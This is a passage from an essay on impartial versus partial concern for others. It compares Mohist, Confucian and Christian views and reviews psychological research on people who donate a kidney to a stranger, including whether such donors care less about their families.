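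There is evidence for both readings. In their slogans, the Mohists tell people to regard others' families as they regard their own, which sounds like equal concern. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their examples require little more than ordinary decency. People should refrain from attacking others, be good fathers and sons, help neighbours in need, and look after old people and orphans who have no family. The Mohists also counted fathers' kindness and sons' devotion among the benefits of inclusive care.

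Later Mohists held that we should care equally for everyone but benefit some people more than others, depending on our relationship to them. A woman who followed this rule might pay her brother's rent without thinking that his welfare mattered more than a distant child's, much as Goodin's lifeguard watches her own stretch of water without thinking that the swimmers there matter more.

The difference matters to anyone who cites Mozi in support of impartial beneficence. If he meant equal concern, the woman who gives her family a weight of 0.8 and strangers 0.05 falls far short of it. If he meant only that nobody should be left out, she may already comply, and his doctrine would condemn the warlords of his day but few of his readers today.

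### One root or two

Confucians think people learn to care for others at home. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his circle, the disciple Master You says that devotion to parents and respect for elder brothers are the root of humaneness (*ren*), the central Confucian virtue. On this view, someone who tried to care about all humanity without first loving his parents would not care properly about anyone.

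Mencius, who lived about a century after Mozi, attacked inclusive care. In passage 3B9, he complains that two doctrines fill the world. The followers of Yang Zhu teach "each for himself", which Mencius says denies one's ruler, and the Mohists teach inclusive care, which he says denies one's father. He concludes that to have neither ruler nor father is to be a beast.

The podcast This Is the Way distinguishes two interpretations of this insult, one about how Mohists behave and one about their attitudes. The claim about behaviour seems unfair, since Mozi wanted sons to be filial, but the claim about attitudes is more plausible. A son might feed his elderly father, nurse him and bury him properly, while regarding him as one more old man with needs. Many fathers would feel that something was missing, just as Anne might on hearing why John takes such good care of her. Even so, this complaint would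 show at most that equal concern is a poor attitude for a son, not that he should care little about other people's fathers.

In passage 3A5 of the *Mencius*, Mencius argues with a Mohist called Yi Zhi, whom he never met, through a student who carried their messages. Mohists believed in cheap funerals, but Yi Zhi had buried his parents lavishly, and Mencius accused him of treating them in a way that Yi Zhi himself considered dishonourable. Yi Zhi replied that the Confucians praised ancient rulers for treating the people as if cradling a baby, which he took to mean that we should love everyone without distinction, but begin with our parents.

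Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that a man feels the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his own brother's child. He said that Heaven gives each thing one root and that Yi Zhi had given it two. He then imagined how burial began. Long ago, people threw their dead parents into ditches. When they passed by some days later and saw foxes and flies eating the bodies, they broke into a sweat. Nobody was watching, so the sweat came from their true feelings. They fetched baskets and shovels from home and covered the bodies. Yi Zhi was silent for a while and then said he had taken the point.

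Readers still argue about what the two roots are. *This Is the Way* suggests that one is human nature and the other is probably doctrine, so that Yi Zhi's feelings about his parents conflicted with his theory. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* reads Mencius as objecting that Mohists held both particularist and universalist attitudes.

If Mencius is objecting that Yi Zhi's feelings conflicted with his theory, the criticism is fair, though Yi Zhi could have answered it by changing his feelings instead of his theory. If Mencius is objecting that Yi Zhi cared about people in two different ways, the same objection may apply to Mencius himself. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child's parents were. That alarm does not seem to grow out of love for one's own family. Mencius could reply that both feelings belong to a single human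 nature, but a Mohist could say the same of equal concern and the wish to begin with one's parents.

The story about the ditch also proves less than Yi Zhi conceded. It explains why children bury their parents, and it may show that love for parents is natural. But it doesn't justify lavish funerals, since it only describes covering a body with earth, and a natural feeling can still need correcting.

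### The king and the ox

Mencius wanted concern for strangers to grow. In passage 1A7 he tells King Xuan of Qi a story he has heard about the king. The king saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so its blood could consecrate a new bell. The king could not bear the ox's whimpering and ordered the man to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius says the king acted from kindness and chose the sheep because he had seen the ox but not the sheep.

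Mencius goes on to argue that a king who can pity an ox can pity his people. If they suffer, he is unwilling to help them rather than unable. Like Mozi's critics, Mencius uses Mount Tai as an example. Someone who says he cannot carry the mountain over the sea is telling the truth, but someone who says he cannot help an old man crack his joints is merely unwilling. Mencius compares ruling kindly to helping the old man, since the king is able to do it.

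Mencius tells the king to treat the old people in his own family as they deserve, then extend this treatment to the old people in other families, and to do the same for the young. In 7B1 he describes a humane person as one who extends his love from those he cherishes to those he does not. This love weakens as it extends. In 7A45 he says that a morally exemplary person loves his parents, is humane towards people in general, and merely cherishes other things.

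So Mencius would object if the woman became more impartial by caring less about her brother, but not if she gave strangers more weight while still treating him as a brother. He would probably call that moral improvement, in her motives as well as her conduct, because she would be feeling for more people what she already felt for a few. Slote's account of graded empathy is similar.

It is hard to tell how far extension should go. Mencius advises the king to measure his heart, as one weighs things on a scale, but does not say how much compassion is enough. The ox is also a worrying precedent, because the sheep still died. Mencius doesn't suggest that the king should have extended his pity to the sheep. He says that a good person who has heard an animal's cries cannot bear to eat its flesh, and so keeps away from the kitchen. People who want to keep buying pianos could likewise avoid hearing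 about the thirty children.

Mencius wanted rulers to face their subjects' hunger. He told the king to make sure that every household had mulberry trees for silk and enough land to feed eight people, and not to call farmers away during the growing season. He praised King Wen for giving priority to widows, widowers, orphans and childless old people, nearly the same groups Mozi wanted to protect. On policy, the two philosophers disagreed much less than Mencius's insults suggest.

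A king can help strangers by changing taxes and land law, and his office makes him responsible for everyone in his realm. The woman has no such office, and the children live in another country. Mencius shows how she could come to care more about them, starting from what she feels for her brother, but he doesn't say clearly when their needs should come before her brother's.

### Does devotion to family corrupt?

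Two famous stories suggest that Confucian devotion to family can go too far. In the *Analects*, a duke boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers cover up for sons and sons for fathers, and that there is uprightness in this. In *Mencius* 7A35, a student asks what the sage-king Shun would have done if his father had killed a man. Mencius says Shun would have let his minister of crime make the arrest, then thrown away his throne like a worn-out shoe, carried his father off in secret, and lived happily with him by the sea.

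In the early 2000s these stories set off a long dispute among Chinese philosophers about whether Confucianism is a source of corruption. Liu Qingping, the leading critic, argued in *To Become a Filial Son, a Loyal Subject, or a Humane Person?* (2009) that Confucius and Mencius praise humane love for everyone but put filial piety or loyalty to rulers above it when they conflict. In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?*, Liu asks readers to consider the family that lost the sheep, which might have been their only one. By keeping quiet, the son protects a reputation his father does not deserve and leaves the victims without help he could easily give.

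Guo Qiyong defended the Confucian position against Liu and collected the main contributions in a 2005 book. Deng Xiaomang later renewed the criticism, and Guo and his former students replied. *Is Confucianism a Source of Corruption in Chinese Society?* (2014) describes this second round of the dispute.

Confucians have a reasonable answer in the sheep case. Many legal systems today excuse people from testifying against a husband or wife, and some extend this to parents and children, partly because forcing families to inform on each other damages something valuable. But helping a killer escape, as Shun does for his father, is different from refusing to testify. Shun at least does not abuse his office, since he neither blocks the arrest nor pardons his father, and he gives up the throne before he flees, but the dead man's family would still be right to complain.

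Whether such teachings corrupt a whole society is an empirical question, as Sarkissian argues in *Do filial values corrupt?*. He surveyed the evidence and found no stable or direct relationship between filial values and corruption. Other cultural traits, on which China ranks high, predicted corruption better. This undermines the claim that devotion to parents causes bribery and nepotism in China. It does not answer Liu's moral objection, because hiding a theft wrongs the owner of the sheep even in a country without corruption.

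Liu's objection concerns relatives who gain by wronging others. A woman who pays her brother's rent out of her own savings doesn't steal or conceal anything. Anyone using Liu's argument against her would first have to show that the money already belonged, morally, to the children.

### The Christian order of love

Christians inherited a command to love their neighbours as themselves, and a parable, the Good Samaritan, in which the neighbour is a foreigner who stops to help a wounded man. They still had to decide whom to help first. Augustine, in *On Christian Doctrine*, says that we should love all people equally, but since we cannot do good to everyone, we should pay special attention to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closer to us. If two people equally needed something we could give to only one of them, he says, we would have to draw lots, and he treats closeness as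 a lot already drawn by chance.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas independently took Mencius's side against Yi Zhi. In his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 26), he considers the view that we should love everyone equally and favour those close to us only in what we do for them, which is almost exactly what Yi Zhi said to Mencius. Aquinas calls this view unreasonable. He argues that we should wish everyone the same ultimate good, eternal happiness, but love those closest to us more intensely. He adds that different ties take priority in different matters, with kin coming first in family life and fellow citizens in civic affairs.

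Aquinas thinks need can outweigh closeness. In question 31 he says that one should help a stranger in extreme need before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another needier, he thinks no general rule can decide between them, and a prudent person has to judge the case.

This doctrine became front-page news in January 2025, when the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, a Catholic convert, used it on Fox News to defend his government's immigration policy. He said it was a Christian idea that you love your family first, then your neighbours, your community and your fellow citizens, and only then turn to the rest of the world. When the British writer and former minister Rory Stewart objected, Vance told people to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love", and asked whether anyone thought they owed a distant stranger as much as their own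 children.

Pope Francis replied in a letter to the American bishops on 10 February, without naming Vance. He accepted that a nation may protect itself from violent criminals but condemned mass deportation. He wrote that Christians find the true order of love by meditating on the Good Samaritan and on a fraternity open to everyone, and that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people and groups.

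Vance told a Catholic prayer breakfast later that month that the criticism had surprised him, and he called himself a "baby Catholic" who did not know everything about the faith. Earlier in February, an account in the name of Cardinal Robert Prevost had shared a *National Catholic Reporter* column headed "JD Vance is wrong: Jesus doesn't ask us to rank our love for others". Prevost became pope in May, after Francis died, and took the name Leo XIV.

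Vance's question about children has good support in Aquinas, who, contrary to the headline, ranks our love for others. Vance's account of the order is harder to defend if "after that" means that strangers must wait until everyone closer is looked after. Families and countries always have some unmet need, so strangers might wait for ever, whereas Aquinas lets urgent need take priority over closeness.

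The order of love does not clearly support strict immigration policy either. Augustine counts closeness of place as a reason to help one person before another, and an undocumented migrant who lives next door is closer in that sense than a fellow citizen two thousand miles away. Francis's appeal to the Good Samaritan also fits this migrant well, since the Samaritan helped a man he came across on his journey.

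The parable gives less guidance about thirty children on another continent whom the woman will never meet. Aquinas's exception for extreme need might not cover them either, because he seems to have meant danger to life, and they stand to lose their sight. But they are far needier than her brother, who is far closer to her, and Aquinas refused to lay down a rule for such cases. If she weighed both claims honestly and sent the money abroad, Aquinas would have no ground for saying that she had loved her brother too little.

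## People who give a kidney to a stranger

Mrs Jellyby, Zohny's Beneficent and Wolf's moral saints are all invented. Psychologists have looked for real people with unusually strong concern for strangers, and many of those they study have given a kidney to someone they did not know. These donors go through long screening, an operation and pain afterwards, all without pay, and *Is costly punishment altruistic?* notes that they often meet scepticism and even derision. They are very rare. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) counts 473 such donations in the United States in 2021. Britain had 48 in the year to March 2024, according to *Alternate Choice Organ Counselling in Altruistic Non‐Directed Solid Organ Donation*.

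Psychologists value people who give a kidney to a stranger as research subjects because the donation is evidence of altruism that doesn't rely on questionnaires, in which people may describe themselves as they would like to be. Psychologists call these donors extraordinary altruists, a term that also covers people who risk their lives to rescue others. Much of the research comes from Abigail Marsh's laboratory at Georgetown University.

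### The social discounting task

Social discounting means being willing to give up less for someone the more socially distant they are. To measure it, researchers ask people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them. Number 1 is their closest friend or relative, and number 100 is someone they might recognise but may not know by name. They then make nine choices about each of the people numbered 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

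*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a choice about number 10. A participant can keep $155, or keep $75 and give number 10 $75. The generous option is the same in all nine choices, while the selfish sum ranges from $155 down to $75 in steps of $10.

Suppose she keeps the money when the selfish sum is 125 dollars or more and shares when it is 115 or less. Her switching point is about 120 dollars, so she will give up 45 dollars (120 − 75) for number 10 to receive 75. In effect, she values each dollar that goes to number 10 at 60 cents of her own. The researchers then fit a curve to her answers for all seven people:

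v = V₀ ÷ (1 + k × N)

Here v is the amount she will give up, N is the other person's place on the list, V₀ is the amount before any discounting, and k is the rate at which her generosity falls. The figures below compare two invented values of k, with V₀ set at 85 dollars.

| | Number 1 | Number 5 | Number 20 | Number 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.06 | $80 | $65 | $39 | $12 |
| k = 0.015 | $84 | $79 | $65 | $34 |

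Both people would give up about the same amount for their closest friend, but the second would give up nearly three times as much as the first for person number 100. She still favours the people closest to her, but by a smaller margin.

In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues gave the task to 21 kidney donors and 39 controls. Georgetown University (2017) reported that donors gave up as much for person number 100 as controls did for person number 20. If both curves start at the same height, the donors' k must have been a fifth of the controls'.

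Donors apparently care more than other people about what happens to strangers, without feeling closer to them. Feeling as close to strangers as other people feel to their friends could have explained the donors' behavior, so the researchers asked participants to place figures on a screen, nearer to or further from a figure representing themselves. In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) reports that donors and controls placed the figures at virtually the same distances.

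Kalenscher also points out that the money was imaginary and that the donors presumably knew why they were being studied, so they may have answered as they thought altruists should. The imaginary money is probably the smaller problem. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 students to do the task with or without real payments, and found only weak evidence that the payments affected their answers.

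The task also leaves out much of what impartial beneficence involves. Everyone on the list would receive the same 75 dollars, whether rich or destitute, so the answers show how much closeness matters to a person but not how much need does. Number 100 is someone the participant knows by sight, so the task doesn't test generosity toward a child on another continent. Participants also choose only between themselves and one other person. A donor who gives up 34 dollars for an acquaintance shows that she will accept less for herself, but the task doesn't test whether she would take anything from her brother to help that acquaintance.

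### Six kinds of altruist

Rhoads and colleagues later studied 347 altruists and 207 controls. The altruists were people who had donated a kidney to a stranger or to a particular person, people who had donated bone marrow or part of their liver, aid workers, and people who had won medals for heroic rescues. Usable answers to the social discounting task came from 217 altruists and 58 controls. The table converts the published estimates, which are logarithms, into each group's discount rate as a percentage of the controls' rate.

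| Group | Number tested | Discount rate (controls = 100%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 11 | 15% | 3–68% |
| Kidney donors (to a stranger) | 58 | 26% | 11–65% |
| Aid workers | 41 | 31% | 12–80% |
| Kidney donors (to a particular person) | 57 | 38% | 16–90% |
| Heroic rescuers | 14 | 49% | 11–209% |
| Marrow donors | 36 | 53% | 20–141% |

The result for people who gave a kidney to a stranger supports the earlier finding. The rescuers and marrow donors may not differ from controls, though with only 14 rescuers, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

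People who gave a kidney to someone in particular also discounted less than controls. This is surprising if discounting less is a sign of impartiality, because giving a kidney to a sister, for example, is a partial act. One explanation is that the task measures a general willingness to put other people's interests ahead of one's own, which leads some people to help a sister and others to help a stranger. If so, strong concern for people close to you and for strangers may have a common source.

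Five of the six groups of altruists also scored higher than controls on honesty-humility, a personality trait marked by unwillingness to exploit others for gain. The sixth group, the liver donors, was too small for a reliable test. Four groups reported less personal distress, the tendency to become upset and preoccupied with one's own feelings in an emergency. In that respect they are unlike Beneficent, who cried herself to sleep over other people's suffering.

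A statistical model using these traits and a few others could tell altruists from controls fairly well. Given a random altruist and a random control, it would pick out the altruist about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. However, Rhoads and colleagues tested it on only 55 people.

They also asked two samples of American adults what such altruists are like. Most expected them to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious, open-minded, honest and humble than the average person. The altruists consistently scored higher only on honesty and humility. They were less selfish than other people but not better in every way, which fits Wolf's view that moral goodness is only one part of a good character. But they did not score consistently lower on the other traits, so the result does not support her suspicion that devotion to others crowds out other good qualities.

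### Beneficence and harm

Amormino and colleagues gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 58 controls of similar age, sex, race and education. Donors averaged 4.60 out of 7 for impartial beneficence, and controls averaged 3.98. Each extra point went with 65 per cent higher odds of being a donor (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 134). The difference remained when the researchers left out one of the five beneficence statements, which donors might be expected to agree with because it says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one.

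Donors and controls did not differ reliably in their approval of instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Still, the result should reassure anyone who fears that people who care about strangers will start sacrificing individuals for the greater good. Kahane and colleagues had found that concern for strangers and approval of instrumental harm were nearly unrelated among ordinary people. Amormino's study found no sign of greater willingness to harm even among people who had given a kidney to a stranger.

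The donors' average score of 4.60 is only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so on average they agree rather weakly that people *ought* to be impartial, even though they gave a kidney to a stranger. In interviews they seldom mention moral reasoning, and one called the decision "an instant no-brainer". Many may see the donation as Scheffler would, as something good that they were free not to do. If so, the scale understates how much they care about strangers.

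Donors also placed more moral importance than controls on preventing harm and relieving suffering, but about the same importance on loyalty to one's own group. The people closest to donors do not report poorer relationships, as the title of *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* indicates.

### Fear and pain in the brain

Marsh's group first scanned donors' brains for *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), which compared donors with 20 controls. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to emotion. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* adds that this structure was more active when donors looked at frightened faces, and that they were relatively better at recognising fear. Earlier research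 had found the opposite pattern in psychopaths, so Marsh thinks callousness and extraordinary altruism may be opposite ends of one scale.

*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019), a later study of pain, analysed brain scans of 25 donors and 27 controls. Each participant watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on her thumbnail. They watched again after being told to imagine how she felt, and finally waited for and received the same pressure themselves.

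The researchers trained a computer program to recognise, from brain activity, when a participant was in pain. They then tested whether it could also detect when the participant was watching the stranger in pain, and did the same in reverse. In parts of the brain involved in the unpleasantness of pain, including the right anterior insula, the program did better with donors than with non-donors, because donors' responses to a stranger's pain were more like their responses to their own. The left anterior insula showed the same pattern for the fear people feel while waiting for pain.

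After the researchers told everyone to imagine the stranger's feelings, they no longer found a difference between donors' and controls' responses to pain. Controls may be able to respond much as donors do but need a reminder. A difference in the response to fear remained, in another brain region. The experiment is some evidence that people can respond more strongly to a stranger's pain when asked to, though a change in brain activity lasting a few minutes is very different from donating a kidney.

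Donors and controls rated the stranger's pain nearly the same, at 4.08 and 3.93 out of 7. Donors needed considerably more pressure on their thumbs than controls did before they called the pain "slightly intense", perhaps because surgery had changed how they judged pain. Adjusting for the pressure did not change the results.

None of these findings shows that a donor's brain made her donate. A large amygdala might make people more sensitive to fear, years of attending to others might affect the amygdala, or some third factor might influence both. These are also averages from small groups, so they say little about any one donor. (The 2019 paper reanalyses scans that the laboratory had already used for a 2018 paper, so the two do not count as independent confirmation.)

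The scans do not explain the social discounting results either. Other research has found nerve cells in the amygdala and nearby parts of the frontal lobe that respond to rewards for other people. Rhoads and colleagues suggest that altruists might differ from others in these responses, but they leave this for future work.

### Are donors more empathic?

Rhoads and colleagues found that self-reported empathy did not distinguish altruists from controls. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that donors have heightened empathic ability. The study compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger with 176 members of the public and 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

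The findings conflict partly because the teams counted different things as empathy. Law and colleagues included low scores for psychopathy, which Rhoads and colleagues treated as a separate trait, and low scores for alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions. Donors scored lower than the public on both. They were not reliably better at identifying emotions in written statements, a test of ability rather than a self-description, and did not score reliably higher on a measure of empathy for people outside their own group.

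But different definitions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both teams used the same questionnaire to measure empathic concern, and only Law and colleagues found that donors scored higher. Sample size is an unlikely explanation, since Rhoads and colleagues had twice as many people who had donated to strangers. A more likely explanation is the choice of controls. Rhoads and colleagues recruited theirs through flyers and a register of research volunteers, and people who volunteer for research tend to be more helpful than average. Law and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Donors might therefore stand out less against the volunteers than against the paid respondents. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the finding that Amormino's controls, who also volunteered for research, scored higher on beneficence on average than the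 lay sample Kahane and colleagues recruited online.

The two teams also asked somewhat different questions. Rhoads and colleagues tested which of 25 measures, taken together, best identified altruists. Empathic concern could be somewhat higher among donors and still not help identify them once the model included social discounting.

Effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than the public and did better on puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, but they were no more empathic and were worse at identifying emotions in writing. Donors did worse than the public on one set of these puzzles and better on another. Yet both groups gave away far more of their income than the public's 3.7 per cent. Effective altruists gave 15.6 per cent and donors gave 10.5 per cent. Both groups also chose effective charities more often than the public in an experiment, and thought better of people who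 helped distant strangers instead of doing less good for someone close.

Law and colleagues found no group in which people with more empathy, on their combined measure, were reliably less generous or less impartial. In all three groups, more empathic people were more likely to say that closeness should not determine whom we help. Better reasoners were more likely to choose effective charities, but in two of the groups they gave a smaller share of their income. Critics of empathy argue that it favours people who are near and familiar, so reasoning is a better guide to helping strangers. Empathy may still favour one victim over a hundred, and these correlations do not show that it widens anyone's concern. But they make it harder to believe that people must feel less for others to become more impartial.

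### Which came first

Almost everything researchers know about donors comes from tests the donors took after donating. Donating might itself change people. A donor may come to think of herself as someone who cares about strangers, and answer the test questions accordingly.

Rhoads and colleagues doubt this, because donors usually say that they are not especially altruistic and that anyone in their position would have done the same. In O'Connell's sample, 92 per cent of kidney donors had also given blood, compared with 63 per cent of controls, which suggests a lasting disposition. But donors who describe themselves modestly could still have changed, and some may have given blood after the operation.

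The best evidence would come from testing people before they donate. Amormino and colleagues recruited one person as a control who later gave a kidney to a stranger. They counted that person among the donors, but a single case shows little. Rhoads and colleagues estimate that, to collect enough such cases, researchers would have to test hundreds of thousands or even millions of people and follow them for ten years or more.

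The donors in these studies are also a select group. Hospitals accept only healthy people, 92 per cent of American donors to strangers are white, and those who agree to take part in research may differ from those who don't. Marsh is an author of all the main studies of donors described here, and several of them recruited donors from her laboratory's list, so some donors have probably taken part more than once. A study by an independent team with its own donors could do more to confirm the findings than another study from the same list.

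These donors already have the kind of strong altruism that Persson and Savulescu hope to spread, and they seem no more willing than other people to harm anyone. Marsh takes the 2017 results as a reason for optimism about the average person's capacity for generosity, but that does not follow from the results alone, because these studies only compared people who already differed. To find out whether ordinary people can come to care as donors do, researchers would have to try to change them.

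## Whether concern for strangers is taken from family and friends

Critics of impartiality fear that someone who comes to care more about strangers will care less about the people close to her. The studies of kidney donors described so far hardly test this, because they mostly measured what donors gave up themselves. Some psychologists have asked the public what they think of a person who puts strangers before family. Others have asked the friends and relatives of real altruists, whose answers were more encouraging.

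### What observers think

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, told 192 people about one of two women. Susan, a grandmother, has won $2,000 and can pay to repair her grandson's car or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Janet, an engineer, can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. Some participants read that the woman chose her family, and others that she chose the strangers. In two later experiments, participants rated someone who had given an opinion about a similar case. The table gives average ratings out of 7, with the person who favoured family first in each pair.

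| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a friend | 6.10, 5.05 | 5.39, 4.78 | 5.39, 4.88 |
| As a spouse | 6.09, 4.90 | 5.25, 4.55 | 5.34, 4.55 |
| As a boss | 5.33, 5.33 | 4.75, 4.70 | 5.02, 4.66 |
| As a political leader | 4.53, 5.13 | 4.08, 4.46 | 4.50, 4.51 |
| Morality | 5.91, 5.93 | 5.10, 5.04 | 5.33, 5.30 |

Participants thought that the person who favoured strangers would make a worse friend and spouse, but not that she was a worse person. In the first two experiments, they preferred her as a political leader. The second experiment also measured trust by letting participants send up to 30 cents to the person they were rating, who would receive double and could return some of it. They sent about 18.5 cents whichever view that person held. Participants judged people who approved of killing one person to save several much more harshly, rating them lower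 on every measure.

The person who favoured strangers was still rated above the midpoint of 4 as both a friend and a spouse. Her explanation might have lowered her scores. In the later experiments she said that bringing more happiness to more people was "more important than any duties she has to her grandson". A grandmother who bought the nets but regretted not paying for the car might make a better impression.

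McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, tested whether people judge helping a stranger differently when it means not helping a relative. In one of their stories, John helps a new neighbour carry in her furniture. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he has not spoken to in years. When only one person needed help, 209 participants rated the moral goodness of people like John at 6.27 out of 7 for helping a stranger and 6.07 for helping a relative. When a stranger and a relative both needed help and there was time to help only one, the ratings were 4.91 for choosing the stranger and 5.35 for choosing the relative.

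People admire someone less for helping a stranger when a relative goes without help. John loses 1.36 points for helping the stranger when his cousin also needs him, but only 0.72 for helping his cousin when the stranger also needs him. In a later experiment, though, participants thought better of people who neglected a relative to help a stranger than of people who neglected a relative to do something like play video games. They also favored helping the stranger over the relative when someone's job required impartiality. For example, they thought better of a professor with time for only one of two students if she chose the one she did not know over her cousin's daughter.

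Unlike Everett and colleagues, McManus and colleagues found that people who passed over a relative seemed less moral. This is probably because John's neighbour needs help no more than his cousin does, so he does no extra good by helping her instead, whereas Susan's nets could protect several families. The woman who could save thirty children's sight instead of paying her brother's rent is much more like Susan than John. If observers judged her as they judged Susan, they would not think her immoral for helping the children, but they might not want her as a spouse.

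All these participants gave first impressions of someone they had read a few lines about. A husband has years of other evidence about his wife, and one donation to charity may not change his opinion of her much.

### Donors and the people closest to them

Paige Amormino, Abigail Marsh and two colleagues asked people close to altruists about the quality of their relationships. For *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, they recruited 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 71 controls. Each participant invited the friend, partner or relative closest to them to take part as well.

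The researchers first checked whether donors were less partial. They adapted the social discounting task so that participants divided money between two other people instead of between themselves and someone else. For example, a participant might choose between giving 145 dollars to her closest friend and giving 75 dollars each to that friend and person number 50 on her list. The researchers picked one choice at random and paid out a tenth of the money, so the choices had small real consequences.

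Donors split the money more often than controls did. The researchers scored participants from 0, for never splitting money between the person closest to them and someone more distant, to 1, for always doing so. Each extra 0.1 was associated with about 37 per cent higher odds of being a donor (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 58), after adjustment for age, sex and income. Across the whole study, donors gave significantly more than controls to the more distant person in 26 of 28 comparisons. Seven people make only 21 pairs, so the 28 seem to include seven choices between the participant and someone else. If so, donors gave significantly more to the more distant person in at least 19 of the 21 pairs that didn't include the participant.

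Donors were willing to give up a friend's money as well as their own, but their friends and relatives did not report clearly worse relationships. The people closest to each participant filled in a questionnaire about their affection for the participant, on a scale from −4 to 4. Those close to donors averaged 0.29 points lower than those close to controls (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 lower to 0.07 higher). On a second questionnaire, about companionship, help, intimacy and reliability, they averaged 0.23 points lower on a scale from 0 to 8 (0.71 lower to 0.25 higher).

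Neither difference is statistically significant, but there could still be a real difference. The affection questionnaire has fifteen statements, so a gap of 0.65 would arise if donors' partners marked about ten of them a point lower. The results are compatible with a loss of that size and with no loss. Researchers making a simple comparison of 59 pairs with 71 would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but could easily miss a smaller one. Nearly everyone is fond of the person closest to them, so scores may also have bunched near the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see.

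In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The affection scores were about 4.2 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, and the companionship scores about 2.7 times as likely. These results support the view that donors' relationships are no worse, though the second does so only weakly. They also depend on the researchers' assumption that, if the groups did differ, there was a 50% chance that the difference was larger than 0.7 standard deviations. The Bayes factors are therefore better evidence against a large loss than against a small one.

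The strongest evidence against the claim that impartiality damages close relationships may come from a different analysis, in which the researchers ignored who had donated a kidney and looked only at how people divided the money. If the claim were true, the people who gave away most of their friend's money should have had the least affectionate friends. The model estimated that friends of participants who always split the money were only 0.02 points less affectionate than friends of those who never did, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.54 points lower to 0.50 higher.

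### Couples who agree

The people closest to donors were more willing than the people closest to controls to give up their own money for someone distant. This may explain why they didn't mind the donors' impartiality. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Law, Campbell and Gaesser, in which all raters except the more impartial ones thought less of impartial altruists as friends.

The choices donors made on behalf of the person closest to them closely matched the choices they made for themselves. A donor who gave up a lot of her own money for someone distant would give up a lot of her husband's too. That could be presumptuous, but donors' partners were also generous, so she would often have been doing what he wanted. If he would have split the money himself, it is odd to say she took it from him.

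Among donors, neither scores for impartial beneficence on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale nor tolerance of other people's moral views predicted how evenly they divided money between their closest person and others. The test was unlikely to detect a weak link, because it included only 59 donors, most of whom probably agreed with impartial beneficence to some extent. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that someone whose moral opinions change will also treat her family differently.

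Similarity in outlook between partners also limits what these results can tell us about moral improvement. The study shows that impartial people can have good relationships with those who share their outlook, but it doesn't show what happens when only one person's outlook changes. If a woman becomes much more impartial ten years into her marriage, her husband, who liked her as she was, may not change with her. The researchers think such similarity comes mostly from people choosing friends like themselves, though they note that altruism may also spread from one person to another.

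The choice of participants probably favoured donors as well. Each donor decided whom to invite, and the researchers kept only pairs in which both people finished the survey. A brother who stopped speaking to his sister when she donated a kidney would not have taken part as her partner. Controls also chose their partners, but they had done nothing likely to drive a relative away. The researchers also asked donors' partners about their thoughts and feelings on the donation, but left the answers out of the paper as outside its scope.

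A donor with a contented husband may still have given less to other people close to her, since a busy altruist might protect her marriage while neglecting her brother or an old friend. Helping a stranger can also leave someone less able to help her family, even if she loves them just as much. A woman who has given a kidney to a stranger can't give one to her brother if he needs it later.

### Raising strangers or lowering family

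An even split between a friend and a stranger could mean that the donor cares more about the stranger than other people do, or less about the friend. In the earlier example, a woman gives her family a weight of 0.8 and strangers 0.05. Her family would count four times as much as strangers whether she raised strangers to 0.2 or lowered her family to 0.2. A task in which she only chooses between family and strangers cannot distinguish these changes.

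In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues reported results that help to separate them. They used the same effective altruists, organ donors and members of the public whose empathy and reasoning they had compared. This time they looked at how much moral concern participants had for groups including family and friends, their own community, outsiders, stigmatised people and villains.

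Donors had about as much concern for family and friends as the public did, and more for every other group of people. This looks like concern for strangers growing while concern for family stays the same. Effective altruists also had more concern than the public for every other group, but less for family and friends. They better fit the critics' fear that concern for strangers is taken from family and friends, at least in what they say about morality.

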